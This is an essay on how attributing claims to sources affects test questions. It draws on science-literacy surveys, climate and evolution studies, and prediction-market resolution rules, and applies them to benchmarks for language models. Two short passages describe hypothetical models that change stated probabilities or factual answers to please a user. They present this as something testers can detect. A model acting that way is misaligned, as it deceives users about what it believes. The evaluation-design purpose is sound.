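Wikipedia's editors face the same choice, and their "neutral point of view" policy covers it in detail. Under this policy, they should attribute opinions, and claims that reliable sources seriously contest, to the people who hold them. They should state uncontested facts outright, because "according to astronomers, the Earth orbits the Sun" implies that some serious people think otherwise. Under a companion rule on "due weight", they should give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of what the public or the editors think.

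The rule calls for attributing claims about the origin of COVID-19, and a March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *COVID-19 lab leak theory* mostly does so. Its editors attributed doubt about a laboratory origin to scientists, writing that "most scientists are skeptical" of it. They called natural spillover the "principal hypothesis" without attribution, but that describes the hypothesis's standing, and discovering a leak would not make it false.

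The rest of the sentence describes the scientists as sceptical, "citing a lack of any supporting evidence for a lab leak". It is unclear whether this lack of evidence is the scientists' opinion or Wikipedia's. People don't normally "cite" something unless it exists, so the wording leans towards endorsing the claim that there is no supporting evidence, which the FBI would presumably dispute. Ziegeler found the same uncertainty in the phrase "according to".

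Wikipedia's editors decide what counts as contested by arguing on an article's discussion page until they reach a rough consensus. The arbitration committee can discipline editors but doesn't normally rule on content. Before editors can settle whether sources disagree, they have to agree on which sources are reliable enough to count. They can therefore treat an official dissent as too weak to make a claim contested, as with vaccines and autism.

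Editors who trust only peer-reviewed research will find a majority view on the origin of the virus, with an open alternative, and editors who also count intelligence agencies will find a more even split. Both groups should attribute each view to its source, but they would disagree about how much space each view deserves. For a test writer, the equivalent is how many questions each body gets. A test writer who borrows the attribution rule should therefore record which sources led them to judge the origin contested, so that others can challenge that judgment.

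### What a stated probability can show

Attributed items don't measure what a model itself believes about the virus's origin. To measure that, a tester can ask directly, "What probability would you give that the first human infection came from a laboratory-associated incident?", and repeat the question in different words, much as Ren and colleagues ask for a belief several times. If the answers stay near 30%, that figure is a reasonable measure of the model's belief. If the model then gives a figure of 80% to a user who wants to hear that the virus leaked from a lab, the tester can detect the discrepancy without knowing where the virus came from.

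Nobody can score the 30% itself, because nobody can establish whether there was a leak. A common score for a probability p is the squared error (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For p = 0.3, the penalty is 0.49 if there was a leak and 0.09 if there wasn't. A tester could compare the figure with the average view of virologists or of intelligence analysts, but that would measure agreement with the chosen group. Even proof of a leak wouldn't show that 30% was unreasonable on the earlier evidence, because events with a 30% chance do happen.

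A tester can still mark some mistakes. An engineered virus must have come out of a laboratory, so a model that gives 20% to "engineered" and 10% to "came out of a laboratory" is inconsistent. A tester can also ask how the model's estimate for a laboratory origin would change if records showed that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus before the outbreak. The estimate should rise, and lowering it is an error whichever account is true. A model could pass both checks whether its starting estimate was 5% or 90%.

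## American surveys that asked what science says about evolution and climate

Pollsters compared plain and attributed items long before anyone tried them on language models. Since 1985, surveys for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) have asked people whether it is true or false that today's human beings "developed from earlier species of animals". Scientific bodies agree that this is true, whereas official bodies are divided over the origin of COVID-19. Yet in fourteen of the sixteen surveys up to 2018, fewer than half of the respondents answered "true". The NSF wanted to find out how much science Americans knew, but many respondents seem to have answered according to what they believed.

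### Half the sample got a source

In 2012 the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, tried two wordings of its evolution item. Half of the respondents got the plain statement, and the other half got it with "according to the theory of evolution" in front. The survey team did the same with "the universe began with a big explosion", adding "according to astronomers" for half of the sample. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, gives both wordings in *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*. Of the 2,256 respondents, 1,152 got the plain items, according to the National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020).

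On evolution, 48% of respondents given the plain item answered correctly, compared with 72% of those given the attributed one. On the Big Bang, the figures were 39% and 60%. Each respondent got one of the two wordings at random, so the two groups should have known about the same amount of science. With more than a thousand people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points.

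The 2012 experiment repeated one that the University of Michigan's Survey of Consumer Attitudes ran in 2004. The same two pairs of wordings had produced much the same result then, according to the 2006 edition of the National Science Board's *Science and Technology* chapter. The General Social Survey tested the Big Bang pair again in 2016.

| Year | Claim | Plain item correct | Attributed item correct |
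|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Evolution | 44% | 74% |
| 2004 | Big Bang | 35% | 62% |
| 2012 | Evolution | 48% | 72% |
| 2012 | Big Bang | 39% | 60% |
| 2016 | Big Bang | 39% | 69% |

The National Science Board has published two figures for the share of Americans who answered the plain evolution item correctly in 2004. Its 2006 chapter gives 44%, and its 2020 table gives 42%. A question worded "according to the National Science Board, what share of Americans answered correctly in 2004?" therefore has two right answers unless it also names the edition.

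In 2016 the survey also asked about elephants instead of human beings, without naming a source. The 2018 edition of the National Science Board's *Science and Technology* chapter reports that 74% answered correctly, against 52% for the human version. Changing the animal raised the score about as much as adding a source had four years earlier. This suggests many people know the theory but resist applying it to themselves. It doesn't prove they know it applies to humans, since someone can sincerely believe that elephants evolved and people didn't.

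### How the plain items left the official scale

The National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, publishes the survey results every two years in *Science and Engineering Indicators*. It cut the section on evolution and the Big Bang from the 2010 edition. John Bruer, the chapter's lead reviewer, had recommended the cut because he considered the questions "blunt instruments", according to NCSE's *What happened to evolution at the NSB?* Louis Lanzerotti, who chaired the responsible committee, called them flawed because "the responses conflated knowledge and beliefs" (Guinnessy 2010, *A fresh look required for S&T indicators survey?*).

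The cut annoyed many people. Joshua Rosenau of NCSE called it "intellectual malpractice" to discuss American science literacy without evolution, and a White House spokesman said the administration counted on the Board for complete reporting. The deleted text compared the 45% of Americans who answered correctly in 2008 with 78% in Japan and 70% in Europe. Mooney (2010), in *Why Did NSF Cut Evolution and the Big Bang*, accepted that religion explained the American figure but did not think this made it less worth reporting.

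Jon Miller, who devised the evolution item, asked the Board how anyone could call a person scientifically literate who says that the Earth is at the centre of the universe even though scientists think otherwise. The official scale still includes a plain item on whether the Earth goes around the Sun, and nobody proposes to preface it with "according to astronomers". Lanzerotti's reason for treating evolution differently holds only if people's answers about evolution don't reflect what they know. The 2004 experiment had already given some evidence that they don't, which makes his position more defensible than it sounded in 2010.

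NCSE's *Evolution at the NSB redux* reports that in 2011 the Board conceded that cutting the text had been a mistake and announced that it would test attributed wordings. Miller objected to these too, arguing that nobody says "According to the weatherman, we had a tsunami". Wikipedia's policy against attributing uncontested facts reflects the same concern. This is right as advice on prose, but a test question doesn't assert anything. It names a source to find out whether the respondent knows what that source says.

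The 2012 edition discussed both items again, but the Board kept them off the knowledge scale, which still had nine items, down from eleven. The Board's new argument was that including them "has little bearing on the summary portrait" of what Americans know, as NCSE's *Evolution (partly) restored to NSB report* noted. They were still off the scale in 2020, according to NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2020*.

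If surveys had replaced the plain items altogether, researchers could not have tracked whether Americans themselves accept evolution. NCSE's *Public acceptance of evolution in the United States, 1985–2020* (2021), which draws on 35 years of polls, found that a majority now do. The attributed item's results alone, 74% in 2004 and 72% in 2012, would not have shown that change.

### Is the easier question a better one?

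The rise from 48% to 72% doesn't show that the attributed item measures knowledge better, because wording that gives away the answer also raises scores. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) warns that mentioning scientists may cue people to answer correctly for reasons other than knowledge. It also raises the possibility that people who reject human evolution on personal grounds know less science in general, in which case the plain item would capture a real difference in knowledge.

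To check, the Board used the nine items that remained on the scale, which cover such matters as whether antibiotics kill viruses and whether electrons are smaller than atoms. If an item measures scientific knowledge, people who get it right should also do better on these nine. The Board compared the average scores of those who answered each version correctly with the scores of those who didn't:

| Version | Gap on the nine-item scale |
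|---|---|
| "According to the theory of evolution", humans | 1.7 points |
| Plain, humans | 1.1 points |
| Plain, elephants | 1.0 point |
| "According to astronomers", Big Bang | 1.7 points |
| Plain, Big Bang | 1.3 points |
| Plain, the universe is expanding | 1.0 point |

The National Science Board concluded that the attributed items are better indicators of factual knowledge. The elephant item makes this more convincing because about as many people get it right as get the attributed human item right, but its gap is much smaller. The attributed item's easiness alone therefore can't explain the 1.7 gap. The wording also doesn't seem to simply prompt people to answer "true", because that would add uninformed respondents to the group who answered correctly and shrink the gap.

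The word "evolution" may still be a subtler cue. Someone who is good at tests and has a fair vocabulary can work out from it that, according to the theory, species developed from earlier ones, and such people probably do well on the other nine items too. The theory of evolution also entails the claim more or less by definition, while the astronomers' item requires some idea of what astronomers think. The right answer to both attributed items is "true", so the check couldn't show whether people would also answer "true" when a claim is wrongly attributed to a scientific source.

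### Religious and secular respondents of equal ability

*Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), by the law professor and psychologist Dan Kahan, uses data from an online survey of 2,000 American adults in April and May 2014. Overall, 55% of those given the plain evolution item answered it correctly, against 81% of those given the attributed version. Because averages can hide differences between groups, Kahan also compared how religious and non-religious people who understood science equally well answered each item.

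His measure of understanding was an 18-item test of scientific facts, numeracy and reasoning. From it he estimated each person's ability, θ, using a standard model of how ability relates to the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a person has an even chance of getting it right, and *a* is how steeply that chance rises with ability. An item with *a* close to zero measures almost nothing that the rest of the test measures. If people of equal ability θ in two groups have different chances of getting an item right, the item is statistically biased, whatever its author intended.

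The plain evolution item does badly on both counts. Across the whole sample, the chance of a correct answer rose only from about 50% for people near the bottom sixth of ability to 65% for those near the top sixth. Among people of average ability, the chance was 80% for the less religious and about 30% for the more religious, defined as people one standard deviation below and above the average on a scale of churchgoing, prayer and the importance of religion. For the more religious, the chance fell slightly as ability rose. It was about 23% for a religious person in the top 1% of ability, who would very probably solve a conditional probability problem that 92% of the sample got wrong. Religious and secular people of equal ability did equally well on that problem and on items about electrons and the gases in the atmosphere.

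When the question began with "according to the theory of evolution," the gap between the two groups disappeared, and in both groups people with more ability were more likely to answer correctly. This is the best evidence in the literature covered here that attributing a claim to a source can remove a bias, and it is more specific evidence than a higher average score would be.

The official data partly support this account. In the National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions, by respondent characteristic* (2020), 52% of people with middling scores on the nine-item scale got the plain evolution item right, compared with 54% of those with high scores. On the plain Big Bang item, the figures were 31% and 54%. The case for dropping the evolution item from the scale was therefore stronger than the case for dropping the Big Bang item.

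Kahan concludes that the plain item measures people's identity, and that a religious person who answers "false" is expressing membership of a community. His data show that the answer is a poor indicator of such a person's scientific ability, but not that it is insincere. A devout physicist may know the theory thoroughly and still reject it. The plain item would then have measured a belief accurately, and the only error would be labeling it "scientific knowledge".

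Kahan concedes on the website of his Cultural Cognition Project that the attributed item may be too easy, because nearly everyone with even moderate ability gets it right. He would prefer to ask about natural selection, mutation and genetic variation.

### A climate test with the scientists named

Kahan tried the same remedy on a subject that divides Americans by party. He asked the same 2,000 people nine questions about climate science, most of which began "Climate scientists believe that". Here are the claims in short form, with the correct answer and the share of people who got each one right.

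| Claim credited to scientists | Key | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Warming will flood many coastal regions | True | 81% |
| Which gas makes atmospheric temperatures rise? | Carbon dioxide | 75% |
| The 2000s were warmer than the 1990s | True | 69% |
| Nuclear power contributes to warming | False | 52% |
| Warming will have good effects as well as bad | True | 51% |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will reduce photosynthesis | False | 32% |
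| Warming will increase the risk of skin cancer | False | 31% |
| Warming has already made hurricanes more frequent and severe | False | 21% |
| Melting the North Pole's icecap would raise sea levels | False | 14% |

He also asked, without naming a source, whether the Earth has been getting warmer and, if so, whether human activity is the main cause. Among people of average science comprehension, a liberal Democrat had close to an 80% chance of saying yes to both, and a conservative Republican had less than a 20% chance. The gap was wider among people one standard deviation above average, at 90% and 13%.

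Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers to the attributed questions, and Kahan writes that "everyone has gotten the memo" about what climate scientists believe. Conservative Republicans were as likely as liberal Democrats to name carbon dioxide. They did a little worse on coastal flooding, but a conservative Republican with average climate knowledge still had a more than 70% chance of attributing the claim to scientists. Total scores were not meaningfully related to people's politics or to whether they believed in human-caused warming.

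The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. He had tested the same claim about evolution with and without a source, but he didn't do this for climate, because none of the nine questions asks whether scientists believe that humans are the main cause of warming. Several presuppose human causation by opening with "human-caused global warming". The contrast in party gaps is far too large to ignore, but some of it could come from asking about different claims.

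The answer keys are looser than they look, too. "Climate scientists" is a source without a document, like "the CDC". Kahan's evidence for what they believe comes from places such as a government agency, a science museum and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. For the hurricane question he relied on the IPCC's 2013 report, which had "low confidence" that humans had changed tropical cyclones. That supports "false" for the statement that scientists believed it, but a respondent could easily take "false" to mean that scientists had ruled it out. The item has no date, and the IPCC has published a newer assessment since, so anyone who reuses it has to check the key again. (For the North Pole question, Kahan's list of sources includes a "but see".)

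### Answering from a stereotype of the source

Random guessing would get about half of true-or-false questions right, but the table shows that respondents did much worse than that on photosynthesis, skin cancer, hurricanes and the North Pole. They credited scientists with alarming claims, whether or not scientists make them.

Two of the true-or-false statements, those on flooding and on the warmer decade, are both alarming and true. On average, 75% of respondents said climate scientists believe them. Five others are alarming but false, and if everyone who missed these answered "true", an average of 70% said climate scientists believe them. The sample as a whole therefore hardly distinguished what climate scientists believe from what they don't.

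The pattern suggests that people had a rough idea that climate scientists say things will get worse, and used this stereotype of the source to work out answers to questions they knew nothing about. A general inclination to answer "true" probably doesn't explain the pattern, because only 51% correctly answered "true" to the statement that warming will have good effects as well as bad.

Kahan discusses this pattern and attributes it to emotion. He thinks most people associate global warming with dread and so pick whichever answer sounds more dangerous. This may well be true of people who worry about the climate, but it is an odd explanation for the right-leaning respondents. They made the same mistakes, even though 58% of them denied that there was solid evidence of warming at all. About 70% of conservative Republicans with average climate knowledge attributed the claim about skin cancer to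 scientists. People who think climate scientists exaggerate would give the same answers without feeling any dread.

This also weakens the finding about politics. Left-leaning respondents did somewhat better where the alarming claim was true, and right-leaning ones where it was false, so their advantages offset each other in the total. Somebody who said scientists accept every alarming claim and no reassuring one would get three of the nine questions right, while somebody who did the reverse would get six. Democrats would have come out ahead if the test had included more true alarming claims, and Republicans if it had included fewer, so the small gap in total scores depends partly on which questions Kahan chose.

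Kahan argues that voters need only recognise that scientists consider warming dangerous, not know the details. That is a reasonable standard for voting but a poor one for a test of source recall, where a correct answer on flooding should mean that the person has some idea of what scientists say about flooding. Kahan deserves credit for including false claims, which the evolution and Big Bang surveys lacked, because without them nobody could have seen the stereotype affecting people's answers.

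How a question cites its source may also affect the answers. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2014 whether scientists generally agree that humans evolved, 60% said yes, according to NCSE's *Views on evolution among the public and scientists*. In Kahan's survey of the same year, 81% accepted the statement worded "according to the theory of evolution". Kahan suspects that people hear questions about scientific consensus as a challenge to their own side. A simpler explanation is that people can work out what a theory says from its name, but not how many scientists accept it.

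### Does knowing the theory go with accepting it?

Kahan holds that saying one believes in evolution does not correlate with understanding it, relying on several small studies, mostly of students. Weisberg and colleagues (2018), in *No Missing Link*, tested the idea on 1,100 Americans chosen to match the population. Their 17 questions, worth up to 26 points in total, covered inheritance, variation, natural selection and adaptation. Each included "according to scientists" or "scientists would think", so that people who reject the theory could still show that they knew it. A general sense that scientists favour evolution would not be enough to score well, and 68% of the sample scored below 60%.

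For acceptance, the researchers asked how animals and plants came to exist and offered four answers. Average knowledge scores rose with the part that people gave to nature:

| Answer chosen | Average score out of 26 |
|---|---|
| God created them more or less as they are now | 11.8 |
| They developed naturally, with God guiding the process throughout | 12.3 |
| They developed naturally, after God set up the process | 14.3 |
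| They developed entirely naturally | 15.2 |

The difference between the first two groups could be chance, but the other differences are too large to be chance. Knowledge still predicted acceptance after the researchers controlled for religiosity, politics, age, sex and education. For a person of average religiosity, each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing one of the last two answers by about 1.17. The link was weaker among more religious people. The published coefficients imply a multiplier of about 1.09 for someone one standard deviation more religious than average, and about 1.27 for someone one standard deviation less religious.

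These data go against Kahan's claim that knowledge and acceptance are unrelated, but much of the disagreement comes from what each side asked. Kahan's plain item is about human beings and allows only "true" or "false". Weisberg and colleagues asked about animals and plants, and let people accept evolution without giving up God. Among the most religious respondents who also knew a lot about the theory, 79% chose the third answer, in which God set things going. Kahan's item forces such people to choose between sounding irreligious and sounding ignorant, and his results reflect that choice. The later study shows that many people avoid it if they can.

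A single survey also cannot show whether learning about evolution leads people to accept it or accepting it makes them readier to learn about it, as Weisberg and colleagues acknowledge.

Even if the link is taken at face value, it is too weak for anyone to infer a person's beliefs from an attributed score. A high score only makes acceptance more likely. Scores vary so much within each group that a randomly chosen creationist would outscore a randomly chosen believer in entirely natural evolution about a quarter of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

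### "According to science" in a biology class

Hodson, Bourne and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap*. They studied students at a large, private religious university in the western United States, nearly all of them members of the same conservative Christian denomination. Before the course reached evolution, they gave 384 students five statements about it and another 385 the same statements prefaced with "According to science". The two groups accepted evolution to the same degree on a separate questionnaire, so there is little reason to think that one began with more believers.

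The preface raised the average score from 23.2 to 24.2 out of 30. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a third of a standard deviation, much less impressive than the surveys' jump of more than 20 percentage points. It may be small partly because the students were already doing well.

The answer format probably matters more. Students rated how far they agreed with each statement on a six-point scale instead of marking it true or false. A student who "strongly agrees" that, according to science, species evolve might be reporting the scientific position or endorsing it. One who knows the theory but rejects it has no obvious answer to choose. This could cause task confusion, which would shrink the effect of the preface. Hodson and colleagues recognise that the scale measures agreement with knowledge statements more than knowledge itself, and suggest repeating the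 study with right and wrong answers.

The results also don't show why the preface works. Students might have been hiding what they knew to protect their faith, or the word "science" might have reminded them of what they learned in class. The researchers interviewed nobody, so they leave both possibilities open, along with a third, that the phrase put some students off and made them answer against what they thought. One student who saw the preface scored 83% on knowledge and 26% on acceptance, so the two can differ widely in one person, but a single case doesn't show how common this is.

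### What a tester of language models can borrow

Kahan's explanation for people's answers doesn't apply to models, because a model has no congregation whose respect it could lose by saying that humans evolved. If a model answers paired items differently, the cause must be something else, such as its training, its developer's instructions, what the user seems to want to hear, or a misreading of the question. There is also no reason to expect the same 24-point gap in models.

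The experimental design works better on language models than on people. Each person in the 2012 survey saw only one wording, since anyone who saw both might have adjusted the second answer to fit the first. The results could therefore show how many more people answered correctly with one wording than with the other, but not which people would have changed their answers. A tester can give the same model both wordings in separate conversations, many times over, and see which claims it answers differently. The Board's caution still applies if the score rises after a source is added, because source phrases in a prompt can themselves change how a model answers.

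The Board's own check is harder to repeat with language models. It depended on many people who differed in knowledge, so that a gap of 1.7 points could be distinguished from one of 1.1. There are far fewer language models, and many learned from similar text, so they don't count as independent respondents. With a few dozen models, a difference that small could easily be noise.

Models may also rely on stereotypes of sources. A model that had learned only the CDC's reputation for defending vaccines would have scored full marks for source recall until the agency rewrote its autism page, and would then have given wrong answers. A test that includes only the positions everyone expects of a source doesn't distinguish a model that has learned what the source published from one that has learned only its reputation. To distinguish them, a test should include positions that are out of character for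 the source and claims that sound like the source but that it never made, and should report scores on true and false attributions separately. For Kahan's climate items, separate reporting would have put the 75% next to the 70%.

His comparison of people with equal ability also has a close counterpart in tests of models. A tester can give one model the same plain and attributed items twice, once with no information about the user and once with a note that the user is, say, a devout creationist. The model's knowledge is the same both times, so if the plain answers shift and the attributed ones don't, the model is adjusting what it says is true to suit the user while still reporting the science correctly.

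## Forecasting questions settled by a named source on a named date

A forecasting question has no answer when someone writes it. The NSF's pollsters could check their answer key on evolution before interviewing anyone, but someone who asks in May how many jobs the United States will add that month must name the source of the answer in advance. If they choose the source afterwards, every forecaster will know which one would make their forecast right.

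In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 75 cents implies a probability of about 75%. Both need a published rule for settling each question. On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, each contract's text defines the event and often names the sources that settle it, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026).

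### The parts of one contract

Kalshi, a US exchange, offers a monthly contract on job growth. These are its main terms, from Kalshi's *PAYROLLS*:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | The change in nonfarm payroll employment for a given month is above (or below) a stated number |
| Closing date | Trading stops at 8:29 a.m. on the day of the scheduled release, a minute before publication |
| Resolution source | The Employment Situation report for that month from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency that counts jobs |
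| Fallback | If no figure appears within three months, the last available month of data |
| Later revisions | Ignored once the contract has expired |

A forecasting question about monthly US payrolls has to close before the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the figure at 8:30 a.m. Eastern, so that no one can answer after seeing it. A test of language models needs the same rule, because a model that can search the web at 8:31 can look the figure up instead of forecasting it. The question also needs to name that month's report as its source, because the BLS publishes revised figures for the same month in its next two reports.

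The fallback is the weakest part. If the figure for October never appeared, people who had bet on October would be paid according to September. That gives a definite answer, but to a different question. Official figures do sometimes fail to appear. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 stopped the BLS from collecting data for October's unemployment rate, the first such gap in its history, as Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reported. (The payroll figure for October did come out.)

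Kalshi's more general terms for economic statistics, *ECONSTAT*, have a better fallback. They allow a separate outcome, "None", if no figure appears by the stated date, much like the "not stated" option in an attributed item. They also rank the responsible statistical agency ahead of the data provider Trading Economics as a source.

### Four figures for May 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has published four different figures for US job growth in May 2025. The first appeared on 6 June in *The Employment Situation* (2025). The BLS raised it slightly on 3 July (BLS 2025) and cut it by 125,000 on 1 August. The latest figure cited here is from *The Employment Situation* (2026), published in February 2026.

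| Published | Jobs added in May 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2025 | 139,000 | First estimate |
| 3 July 2025 | 144,000 | More replies from employers, new seasonal adjustment |
| 1 August 2025 | 19,000 | More replies from employers, new seasonal adjustment |
| 11 February 2026 | 13,000 | Annual check against unemployment insurance tax records, new seasonal adjustment |

The answer to "According to the BLS as of 15 June 2025, how many jobs did the United States add in May 2025?" depends on which BLS estimate the question refers to. The estimate on 15 June was 139,000. The current estimate for May is 13,000, and the next annual revision will probably change it.

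Moving the question's date to 15 August changes the answer to 19,000 on the "said then" reading and doesn't change it on the other reading. The wording "as of May 2025" would be worse than either date, because the BLS published nothing about May's job growth until June. A strict grader would have to mark "not stated" as correct, although the writer almost certainly wanted 139,000.

A grader who searches for the figure may well find a BLS page from 13 June 2025 titled *Total nonfarm payroll employment increased by 139,000 in May 2025* (2025). The page is good evidence of what the BLS said that day, but a poor guide to how much employment changed in May.

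Polymarket ran a contract on whether the economy would add fewer than 50,000 jobs in May. Its rule specified the report due on 6 June, so traders had nothing to argue about, and the answer was no. The last trades listed on Struct, a website that displays Polymarket data, were at 99.9 cents for "No". The revised May figure published in August would have made the answer yes.

Kalshi's general terms are less clear. They use only "the first non-preliminary release" of a statistic, but the BLS labels a month's first two payroll figures preliminary. Read literally, the terms would settle a question about May on the third figure, 19,000, instead of the first two, 139,000 and 144,000. Kalshi's examples suggest that it means the first published figure, but two careful graders could still disagree by 120,000 jobs.

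A question that named no source or date would be even harder to mark. In its August 2025 report, the BLS said a monthly change had to be about 136,000 jobs to be statistically significant. The first estimate was barely above that, and 19,000 and 13,000 are both far below it. So although we know exactly what the BLS reported on 6 June, this survey can't firmly settle whether US employment grew in May 2025.

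### The dispute over the revisions

President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, on the day of the August report. Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025) reported that the agency confirmed she had been "terminated" and named William Wiatrowski, a longtime official, as acting head. Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the figures but gave no evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that two former commissioners, including Trump appointee William Beach, signed a statement calling the reason for the firing "without merit".

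The evidence since then supports them. A year later, Mutikani found no sign of manipulation, and the BLS had kept reporting job losses in some months. On 7 August 2026 it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Hours later the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm her successor, Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the agency.

This dispute does not change the answer key, because Trump and his critics agree that the BLS reported 139,000 in June and 19,000 in August. They disagree only about why it reported those figures.

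In a filing with its US regulator, however, the exchange Kalshi reserves the right to name a new source after trading has begun if events may have damaged the old one's reliability. This protects traders against a corrupted agency, but it also means that people who bet on the BLS's figure could be paid according to someone else's, and Kalshi would decide when that was justified. Benchmark designers would be wise to give up this power, or at least not to use it after seeing how the models answered.

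### Who won Venezuela's election?

Venezuela held a presidential election on 28 July 2024, and Polymarket offered contracts on whether the incumbent, Nicolás Maduro, or his main opponent, Edmundo González, would win. The Maduro contract would resolve to "Yes" if he won and "No" otherwise, including if the result was still unknown at the end of the year. The primary resolution source was "official information from Venezuela", but "a consensus of credible reporting" would also suffice, according to the rule as quoted in the blog post *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024).

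The two sources soon disagreed. The National Electoral Council declared Maduro the winner with 51.2% of the vote, according to *Hedging Bets*, an anonymous Rekt News piece. The council did not publish polling-station tally sheets to support its result. The opposition said it held more than 83% of the sheets and that they gave González over seven million votes, the news site CriptoNoticias reported. The opposition posted more than 24,000 sheets on a website that showed him winning by about 30 points.

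The opposition's claim had outside support too. The council itself had invited the Carter Center, an American organization that monitors elections. Jennie Lincoln, who led the center's mission, said González had won. *Information Asymmetries and Outside Options on Election Day* (Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles, 2026) treats the election as a case of fraud. The opposition had an obvious interest in the outcome, but unlike the council, it showed its evidence. González almost certainly got more votes.

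Traders had put Maduro's chances at 75–80% before the vote, and the price rose to 95% after the council's announcement. It then fell to 75% on 2 August and 57% on 5 August, as traders realized that the contract might not be settled according to that announcement.

Polymarket leaves such disputes to UMA, a separate blockchain system. Someone posts an outcome, backed by a deposit, and it stands unless someone challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital token vote, which takes another two to four days, and those who vote "incorrectly" lose part of their stake. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes these steps. Because the vote determines which answer counts as correct, a holder has a reason to guess how the others will vote instead of weighing the evidence.

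The first outcome posted was a win for Maduro. After the challenge, the token holders chose González, and by 6 August the market, with more than $6 million in bets, had settled in his favour.

People who had bet on Maduro were furious, and some said that their money had been stolen or that the process was "severely rigged", according to the essay *When prediction markets fail*. The blog post that preserved the contract's wording made the same objection without the bettors' financial motive. It describes Maduro's official win as almost certainly faked, but concludes that the contract should still have gone to him because official information was the "primary" source.

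The word "primary" seems to give the council's announcement precedence over the press. But "will also suffice" can mean that credible reporting is enough on its own, and on that reading each candidate had a source sufficient to make him the winner. Polymarket had named sources so that nobody would have to decide who really won, but the token holders ended up having to decide that. The CDC's conflicting pages posed the same problem, but here the writer of the question created the conflict.

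Other platforms asked about the same election, and the answer depended on the wording:

| Platform | Source named in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | The electoral council's declaration | Maduro |
| Metaculus | The council's official results "or other credible sources" | Maduro |
| Polymarket | Official information, though credible reporting "will also suffice" | González |

Metaculus made much the same mistake as Polymarket and reached the opposite answer. Only Manifold's wording left no room for argument.

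### Naming several sources safely

A question can name several sources if it also includes a rule for disagreements between them. Polymarket's question on the 2024 US presidential election would be settled once the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. If they did not, it would be settled by who was inaugurated on 20 January 2025 (UMA, *U.S. Presidential Election*, 2024). Disagreement among the three would have delayed the answer without producing conflicting ones.

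Polymarket has also improved its wording on Venezuela. A later contract, on who will lead the country at the end of 2026, relies on official information from the government that the United Nations recognizes. The rule, as displayed by Struct, allows information from the UN and credible reporting only if that government doesn't clearly state who is head of state. A similar rule in 2024 would have been easy to apply, because the council's announcement was clear, but it would have settled the contract for Maduro, who, as far as anyone can tell, lost the vote.

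Commenters on the blog post guessed at how often ambiguity arises, but their figures aren't counts. One guessed that Polymarket had three to ten ambiguous settlements a year among more than a thousand contracts. Another guessed that a third of the AI-related questions on Metaculus, and two-thirds of those on Manifold, had significant ambiguities, such as whether a model may search the web during the benchmark in question. The post's author argued in the discussion that ambiguity is far more likely in controversial events, where people most need a trustworthy answer. This matters more to a test writer than the overall rate, because a benchmark on disputed claims consists entirely of such events.

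The day a contract settles is also a poor choice for dating the event. Polymarket settled its Venezuela contract nine days after the election, and the delay depended on UMA's procedure. *Whether Is Not When* therefore dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the contract's rule.

### ForecastBench and its two kinds of question

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with human forecasters. It asks only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, a model cannot have read the answers during training.

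About half of the benchmark's question types are "dataset questions", which a program writes by filling in templates from regularly updated data. The data come from Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia, the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, and ACLED, which records armed conflict. A made-up example is "Will this company's closing share price on 30 January be higher than on 1 January, according to Yahoo! Finance?" The program can supply the company, the source and both dates, then later look up the two prices and record the answer, so nobody has to interpret a news report. Questions about figures that their publisher revises, such as job growth, still need a rule about which version counts.

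The benchmark takes its "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, so it can inherit any faults in their wording. If a forecaster gave Maduro a 90% chance, the Brier score (the squared-error penalty) would be (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 under Manifold's rule and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 under Polymarket's settlement, even though the forecast and the election are the same.

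AI systems have caught up with the benchmark's human standard, a group of "superforecasters" with exceptional forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute projected that models would draw level in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system had become the first to rank above them on market questions, and 17 AI submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions alone.

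The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions, its human standard, in 2024. It estimates how they would do on newer questions, and concedes that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with superforecasters as they were in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, but the objection is fair. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

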